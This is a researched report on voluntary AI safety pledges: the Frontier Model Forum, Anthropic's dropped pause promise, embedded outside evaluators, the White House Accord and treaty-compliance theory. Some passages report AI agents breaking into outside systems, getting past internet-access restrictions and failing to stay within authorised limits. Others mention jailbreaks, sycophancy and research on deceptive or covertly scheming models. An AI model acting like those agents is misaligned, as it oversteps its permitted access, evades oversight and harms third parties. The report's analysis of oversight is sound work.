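Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, named the same six members in June testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board, and it says it does not lobby.

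The Forum's entry conditions are much stricter than those of any pledge. As they stood in September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page required a company to

- show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale
- publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks
- have a review process that could delay or suspend a release
- support safety research, including evaluations by third parties
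- take part in the Forum's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

A company that meets these conditions already fulfills much of the White House commitments. The members' high scores may therefore result more from how the Forum selects members than from anything it does for them after they join.

For membership, a frontier model only has to outperform models that have been widely available for at least twelve months, so a developer almost a year behind the leaders could qualify. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that could contribute. xAI probably meets this capability condition. Its absence from the Forum could mean that it never applied or that it would fail another membership condition.

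Member fees fund the Forum, but its description of its funding gives no amounts. A US association of this type must make its tax return public, but the return only has to show total income, not how much each member paid. The public therefore cannot tell whether Google pays more than Anthropic.

### Sharing information about threats

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the agreement should cover, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards), attempts to attack or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

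A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports or say which companies had supplied them. One company may have supplied nearly everything while the other five only read it. If so, the members would know, whereas the signatories of most pledges don't know how much the others contribute. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it. They can't tell, for example, whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequence.

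Members also use the Forum to protect their business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information there about adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more advanced one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its capabilities. Anthropic has made similar accusations against three Chinese companies, including MiniMax, which signed the Seoul commitments. Stopping the practice could also make AI safer, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. US officials reportedly estimate that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

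Even so, the companies share only a limited amount about distillation, because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. This doubt holds them back even though they stand to save billions, so it may well also limit sharing that mostly benefits the public. The comparison isn't exact, because cooperating against a competitor is legally riskier than warning one about a jailbreak. In an issue brief on sharing information and reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

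### Technical reports and the AI Safety Fund

Anyone can use what the Forum publishes. Its early work included three workstreams on particular threats, one of them biological, according to an update reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum*. In 2025 the Forum published a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice, with advice on setting risk thresholds and testing for dangerous capabilities.

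These reports should have made it easier for the eight remaining Seoul signatories to write a framework, but none had written one by the end of the year, so a lack of public guidance probably wasn't stopping them.

The Forum's four founders announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays outside researchers, mainly to develop better ways of evaluating and red-teaming models. Its initial funding was more than $10 million, but the announcement did not break this down by donor, so nobody can calculate how much came from the largest donors or from AI companies.

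The sum is small for companies of this size. IBM's pledge on water management, for example, was three times as large.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could complete the tests. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have arranged this. The companies published their findings on 27 August.

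Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI gave Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions designed to elicit made-up facts. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes.

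Both companies published results that were unflattering to their own products, which makes it less likely that the exercise was only publicity. It also came close to verification, since each company tested models it had not built. It was not a full audit, because each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better than its rival's. Companies that expect to test each other again may also soften their criticism.

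Other developers could read about the weaknesses for free and look for them in their own models. This makes the published findings a public good supplied by two companies. Calling the other developers free riders for not taking part would be harsh, because such an exchange needs a partner with comparable models and a team able to test them.

### Counting published safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers searched the companies' websites and a large online archive of papers, counting papers from the archive only if the first author worked for one of the three companies. They then sorted the papers by topic and used a language model to check their decisions.

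Two topics accounted for 63% of the papers. Thirty-one papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. None were mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developer.

Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies have most reason to do safety research that improves their reputation, prepares them for regulation or makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback fits this account well because it began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. Only one paper covered deliberately building deceptive models to study them, work that could alarm the public and provide evidence against a company in court. Anthropic's researchers pioneered this work anyway, so commercial incentives don't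 fully explain which safety research companies do.

The study is a better guide to which topics companies researched than to which company did the most research. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared it on the forum LessWrong, in *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy replied that it had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues also mention relevant DeepMind work that their search rules excluded, for example because the first author worked elsewhere. Both problems make Google DeepMind's contribution look smaller than it was.

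*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sample, covering research on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six US universities. It divides the credit for each paper among its authors, so a company with two of a paper's four authors receives half a paper and half of its citations. The table lists the companies' totals beside their White House scores.

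| Company | White House points out of 30 | Generative AI papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 23 (Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 22 | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Meta | 20 | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 24 | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The concentration measures calculated from these figures show how much more uneven the research is.

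| Measure | White House points | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest company's share | 22% | 63% | 58% |
| Top-two share | 43% | 88% | 73% |
| Gini coefficient (maximum 0.8) | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of contributors | 5.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The five companies score almost equally on the checklist, but their published research is about as concentrated as if two or three companies had produced equal shares of it. One reason for the difference is that the checklist caps points, but it also measures things other than research, such as reporting what a model can do. Google DeepMind's lead may partly reflect the number of researchers it employs.

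These totals cover all research on generative AI, and only about 17% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability. Strauss and colleagues report that safety papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind, had far more citations than those from any university. Google DeepMind also wrote more safety papers than any university, but the other companies did not stand out in the number they wrote. Safety citations are therefore probably spread more evenly among these three leading companies than the table suggests.

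Universities also supply much of the shared safety research. After the adjustment for authorship, the six universities produced 438 safety and reliability papers and the five companies produced 255. Counting only companies can therefore make the core look more indispensable than it is.

Citation counts also depend heavily on a few famous papers. The data leave out the main version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's share of the five companies' citations from 15% to 23%.

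### What publication counts miss

Counting papers favours companies with large research departments that encourage staff to publish, and it misses effective safeguards that nobody wrote up. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons a company might keep safety research private. Publishing it might help attackers or competitors, or the researchers might not want the trouble of writing a paper.

Counting only published work would be unfair in a measure of compliance, but unpublished results don't add to shared research, however good they are. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cite a press report that the company may be publishing less for competitive reasons. If so, it is contributing less to shared research, even if its researchers are doing as much work as before.

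Information shared through the Forum benefits five other companies but nobody outside it. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that companies might share sensitive safety research with one another if they did not have to publish it. That could increase sharing while reducing the number of papers.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. When Meta lets the public download a model's weights, academics can examine and modify the model in ways that a paid chatbot service doesn't allow. The resulting papers count towards the academics' universities, and Meta gets no credit for making them possible. Strauss and colleagues also collected papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from Meta's, so their count of 64 papers for Meta is probably too low. But anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards. A fair score would have to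 weigh that risk against the value to researchers, and there is no agreed way to do this.

Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk once a product is in use, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. The companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while the universities published 53. The companies are best placed to do this research because they hold the records of how people use their products, but they also have the most to lose from finding harm. University researchers can't see those records. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving vetted outsiders access to them and giving the companies some protection from liability.

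### The case for and against a small club

With six members, the Forum can agree on more than it could with twenty. The members are few enough to notice when one of them contributes nothing, and they have committed money for several years. They can also exchange material that would be dangerous to publish, such as a working jailbreak or a test for biological risks. If the Forum admitted every signatory of the Seoul commitments, members might share less, because each would have to trust many more companies, including some that have not published a framework.

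But the companies outside the Forum may need this information most. Where attackers can choose the least protected company, a warning shared only among the six members does not help that company. The Forum has used its agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, and it expects some of its material to remain too sensitive to publish. xAI, Mistral AI and Cohere have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code but are not Forum members. They may have to develop similar tests themselves, probably at greater cost and with worse results.

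The Forum plans a trial of sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. If the trial goes ahead, the number of companies that take part and what they receive would be a good test of whether the Forum's benefits reach non-members.

A small group can also write standards that suit its members. It may treat the risks they already test for as the important ones, or require procedures that only a large company can afford. The Forum's focus on weapons and cyberattacks leaves out most of the everyday harms that companies also neglect in their research. This doesn't prove self-interest, since weapons and cyberattacks could do far more damage, but the focus would also suit companies that wanted to avoid scrutiny of their products.

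The question became more pressing in September 2026, when OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The body would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, which means half of the Forum's members would decide who is qualified to check their work.

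The companies' model for the new body is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA is also an industry body, but US law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. Without similar backing, the new body could not make Meta, xAI or DeepSeek follow its standards, although customers, insurers and courts might still come to expect them to.

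## The 2026 pledges on pacing and outside evaluation

In 2023 Anthropic promised to delay its models if its safeguards were not ready, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. That autumn, it and other leading developers made new pledges about letting outsiders inspect their work and slowing down together. So far they have acted mainly on the parts a company can carry out alone.

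### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's original policy matched each level of dangerous capability with safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The company would pause training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, according to the wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

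Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops this promise, citing a "collective action problem". The overall risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. By the company's own account, this situation had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

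Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change:

- Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.
- Governments have been slow to act on AI safety.
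- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone. The first list includes maintaining its current protections against biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Under the second, for example, a developer whose model can automate AI research should make a strong case that even a well-resourced state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

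Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, but only in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All close competitors have strong safeguards.** It will delay until its own are at least as good.

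Neither promise applies if even one close rival lacks strong safeguards, however careful the others are. The first requires Anthropic to have a clear lead, and the second requires its competitors to all have strong safeguards. The second also requires strong evidence of those safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. A developer that publishes nothing therefore makes Anthropic less likely to have to delay, even if that developer's private precautions are good. These terms may have changed in the later versions that METR lists.

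Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such commitments worthless. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

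Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but competition was already a reason to doubt its promise in 2023, when it made it. The people who relied on the promise have a fair complaint. Still, the old policy produced some results. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost, and it believes its example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. This suggests that a leading developer will do a good deal on its own while the cost is reasonable.

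### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", Axios reported.

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each received a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI failed. On the index's numerical scale, where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

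| Category | Highest grade | Companies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 of 9 |
| Current harms | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | 2 of 9 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 of 9 |
| Existential safety | D+ | 6 of 9 |

Every company passed on sharing information, but only three passed on existential safety, which includes keeping control of very capable systems. The White House scores were similarly split between easy promises and demanding ones.

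The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and its panel includes several researchers who share that concern. Reviewers with other priorities might have graded existential safety less harshly. The finding about pause promises depends less on the reviewers' priorities, because anyone can compare the old and new documents, and Anthropic has acknowledged its own change. Firstpost reports that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

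Mistral AI told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argued that businesses can add the controls they need to its models and outsiders can inspect them. Otherwise, it said, a few closed companies decide what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable objection to some indicators, since a developer can't control a model on somebody else's computer. But it doesn't explain why Mistral AI has published no safety framework, since Meta has released open models and published one. Mistral AI also didn't answer the institute's survey, nor did Alibaba, DeepSeek or xAI, and all four may have lost some credit for unpublished work as a result.

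### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. That summer, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems. Amodei asked companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but not to stop training them, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

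Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only the first on its own, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That step would give independent evaluators employee-level access to check Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent.

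The second step was for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments involved where necessary. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that embedded evaluators were "a great idea, and we will do the same". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei but made no specific promise. He said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public.

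A company can admit outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and matching a rival's offer puts it at little competitive disadvantage if both reveal similar things. But a company that slows down alone may fall behind. This probably explains why a pledge on evaluators followed within a day, while no comparable promise has followed the proposal to limit the pace of development.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

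The companies then had to decide what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors.

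Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

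OpenAI's programme came on 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds.
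- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic and Apollo Research's with OpenAI are the easiest to compare, because each evaluator has placed six people inside the company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
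|---|---|---|
| Duration | Permanent, under the September pledge | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Limited to what the agreed investigation covers |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic's leaders encourage staff to work with METR directly | Must involve OpenAI before substantive conversations with staff who lack prior approval |
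| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits on its work |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain those limits essential. Readers can then judge whether a clean report means that the evaluators found nothing wrong or that they couldn't look.

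Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

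That conclusion seems right for now. OpenAI has delivered outside evaluation from more organisations than Anthropic named, but their access falls well short of an employee's. Anthropic has given METR access closer to an employee's. But Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has provided everything "employee-like access" promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

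Both companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's leaders compare the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside a bank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its government examiners. METR has some protection from the pressure this creates because it takes no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. Faculty has less protection because its owner and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together.

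### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the text fits on one page and that President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

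The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and that stop models from gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor.
4. A board committee that reviews compliance.

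A company can do all four regardless of its rivals. The Accord therefore avoids the problem that led Anthropic to drop its pause promise, but it commits companies to much less. Its layers check a company's controls but don't limit how quickly the company may develop new models. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

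CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By 31 December, each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards and would "aim to" have its board committee meet. The listed milestones include no date for publishing an auditor's findings.

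| Promise | Made by | What it depends on | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic | Nobody else | METR in place, others with less access |
| Do the same | OpenAI | Nobody else | Agreements with four assessors, with narrower access |
| Limit the pace of development | Proposed by Amodei | Rival developers and governments | No agreed limit |
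| Coordinate internationally | Proposed by Amodei | The US and Chinese governments | Early steps by the White House, including an incident hotline with China |
| Controls, internal team, auditor and board committee | The Accord's six signatories | Nobody else | Deadlines agreed but not yet due |

The White House met the same six companies in December, so the Accord's signatories had apparently not changed. They included Nvidia and xAI, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which are. The Accord could add the most at Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluation. OpenAI now presents its assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz regards this as a retreat from Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

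### Training pauses and their effect on other companies

OpenAI gave up more by pausing training in 2026 than it would have by only making a pledge. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause on training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got past restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in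 tests.

OpenAI did not make these pauses conditional on its rivals pausing too. The pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop alone, even though Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer promise to. But OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to stop, because its systems had caused harm and further incidents could have led to lawsuits and lost customers. A company might pause for those reasons and still refuse to delay a model whose risks would fall mostly on other people.

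No other company is known to have paused because OpenAI did. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in August, but it was dealing with its own security incidents. The pledge on evaluators had a clearer effect, since Altman explicitly copied Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI then delivered part of it. But both companies belong to the core, and by early December no other developer was publicly known to have let in embedded evaluators, even though Musk supported the idea.

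Two companies from outside the Forum joined the Accord, but the White House recruited them, and both had already published a safety framework. None of the Seoul signatories that still lack a framework has joined.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive explains how he expects good safety practices to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies almost always become more interested in them. If he is right, this works best on companies that compete with Anthropic for staff, which are mostly other leading developers. DeepSeek or a small European developer would probably feel much less pressure. Amodei now also wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, independent audits and limits on the speed of development, which would bind those companies whether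 or not they wanted to follow Anthropic's example.

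## When a broad pledge produces real commitments

The pledges below differ in how precisely they define what a company must deliver, who checks the result, and what the company loses by failing. There are too few of them to isolate the effect of any one condition, because pledges that differ in one respect usually differ in several.

| Pledge | Breadth | Specific deliverable | Deadline | Reporting | Verification | Cost of failure | Measured delivery |
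|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | 16 companies | Few | None | Required for one promise of eight | None | Bad publicity | 53% of indicators on average |
| AI Elections Accord | 27 companies | Few | End of 2024, none for reports | Optional | None | Bad publicity | 6 of 27 answered every request to report |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Safety framework | February 2025 | The framework itself | None required | Bad publicity | 12 of 20 published |
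| G7 framework, launch group | 13 companies | Set questionnaire | April 2025 | The questionnaire | Completeness only | Removal from a list | 13 of 13, one of them six months late |
| G7 framework, version 2.0 | More than 50 organisations | Set questionnaire | None in the pledge | The questionnaire | Completeness only | Removal from a list | About 20 by November 2026 |
| EU code of practice | 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter | Documents, policies and, for a few, a safety framework | Set by the AI Act | To the AI Office | AI Office can inspect | Fines under the Act | No public count |
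| White House Accord (2026) | 6 companies | Internal team, auditor, board committee | December 2026 and January 2027 | No date for publishing findings | External auditor | Bad publicity | Not yet due |
| Climate Challenge | 83 of 132 utilities studied | Chosen by each utility | 2000 | Yearly | None required | None | No detectable overall effect on emissions |
| Responsible Care, before 2005 | 160 firms in 1996 | Over 100 practices | None for results | Self-assessment | None required | Expulsion, never used | No cut in pollution, fewer accidents |

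Only the two environmental programmes have outcome data for both participating and non-participating companies. The figures for the AI pledges mostly show whether companies produced a document, which is a much weaker test.

### Deadlines and outside checks

Of the conditions that help a broad pledge produce real commitments, deadlines have the best support in the AI cases. The number of Seoul signatories with a safety framework rose sharply around the deadline and then stopped rising. METR's March 2025 list named seven signatories that had not published one, and all of them except Nvidia were still on the list in December.

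The G7 framework offers a closer comparison, because the OECD ran both rounds and asked for much the same thing in each. Every organisation in the launch group, which had a deadline, reported, compared with at most 40% of those that pledged to use version 2.0 and had no deadline. The deadline may explain only part of the gap, because the launch group also consisted largely of big companies named in public.

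A deadline also requires a deliverable that people can recognise. Wang and colleagues say the ambiguous wording of the White House commitments was a core reason their two scorers disagreed. They recommend that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They say a 2024 White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse already follows some of this advice.

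The evidence for outside checks is more mixed. Responsible Care members, who checked themselves, had fewer accidents but did not cut pollution. A company may keep a promise without an inspector when breaking it would hurt the company. AI developers, for example, have reason to prevent failures that would embarrass them in front of customers. Verification probably matters most for promises that mainly benefit outsiders.

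The best measured effect of disclosure is the fall in emissions among listed UK companies. That fall came from compulsory reporting of a measurable quantity, and no AI pledge includes such reporting.

Discovery also doesn't deter violations if the consequences are too small. In the earlier example, a company gains 5 by signing, would spend 4 to deliver, and loses 10 if exposed. If it lost only 3, it would do better to break its promise even if it were certain to be caught, because it would keep 2 instead of 1. The naval treaties of the 1920s had this problem. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged a response to the ones it knew about or suspected, according to a history cited in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996).

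### Why high compliance can mean a shallow promise

Downs and his co-authors were responding to scholars who found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars blamed most failures on ambiguous wording, lack of capacity and unforeseen change, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. Downs and his co-authors accept the finding but not the conclusion. They compare the reasoning to judging two school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that rarely rehearses may, by choosing easier music, make as few mistakes as one that rehearses often.

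States also choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Researchers therefore have to judge compliance rates together with a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They illustrate the link between depth and punishment with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. If one cheats, the other returns to its old tariff for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5%. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

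Several celebrated agreements look shallow by this standard. Most of the reduction in ozone-depleting emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol limiting them. The SALT II arms treaty allowed the superpowers to increase their nuclear weapons by 50–70%. By contrast, when trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, states made retaliation against violators nearly automatic. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without providing for enforcement. They doubt how much can be learned from those treaties, though, because the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

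The Seoul record fits their argument fairly well. The promise to publish a framework was about as shallow as possible for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that those frameworks inspired the promise. Still, other companies published nine new frameworks even though there was no formal penalty for failing to do so, which may be more than a strict reading of the theory would suggest.

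In the most demanding Seoul commitment, companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. But each company sets its own threshold and can later revise it. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Stelling and colleagues add that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether companies have kept the commitments in their frameworks. The 60% delivery rate for Seoul covers only publication, so it doesn't show how companies would act on the promise to stop.

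### Whether more members make a pledge shallower

Many scholars have assumed that an agreement must become shallower as it adds members. In a later model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, states vote on a single pollution limit for all of them. If eleven states join, a majority will settle on the limit that the sixth most willing to cut pollution wants. If only the five most willing join, they will settle on the limit that the third wants, which is stricter.

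Gilligan (2004) showed in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this result depends on giving every member the same limit. In his example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth state would emit 2. State 1 proposes a treaty that can set a different limit for each member.

| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
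|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

State 5 cuts its emissions by only a third, but this benefits states 2, 3 and 4 enough that they accept much deeper cuts. Total pollution is therefore lower under the broader treaty.

However, state 5 would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty for that round of bargaining, which he acknowledges is a limitation. AI companies have no such veto, since the others can usually go ahead with a pledge when one company declines. Allowing different duties can therefore remove a reason to keep reluctant members out without giving them a reason to join.

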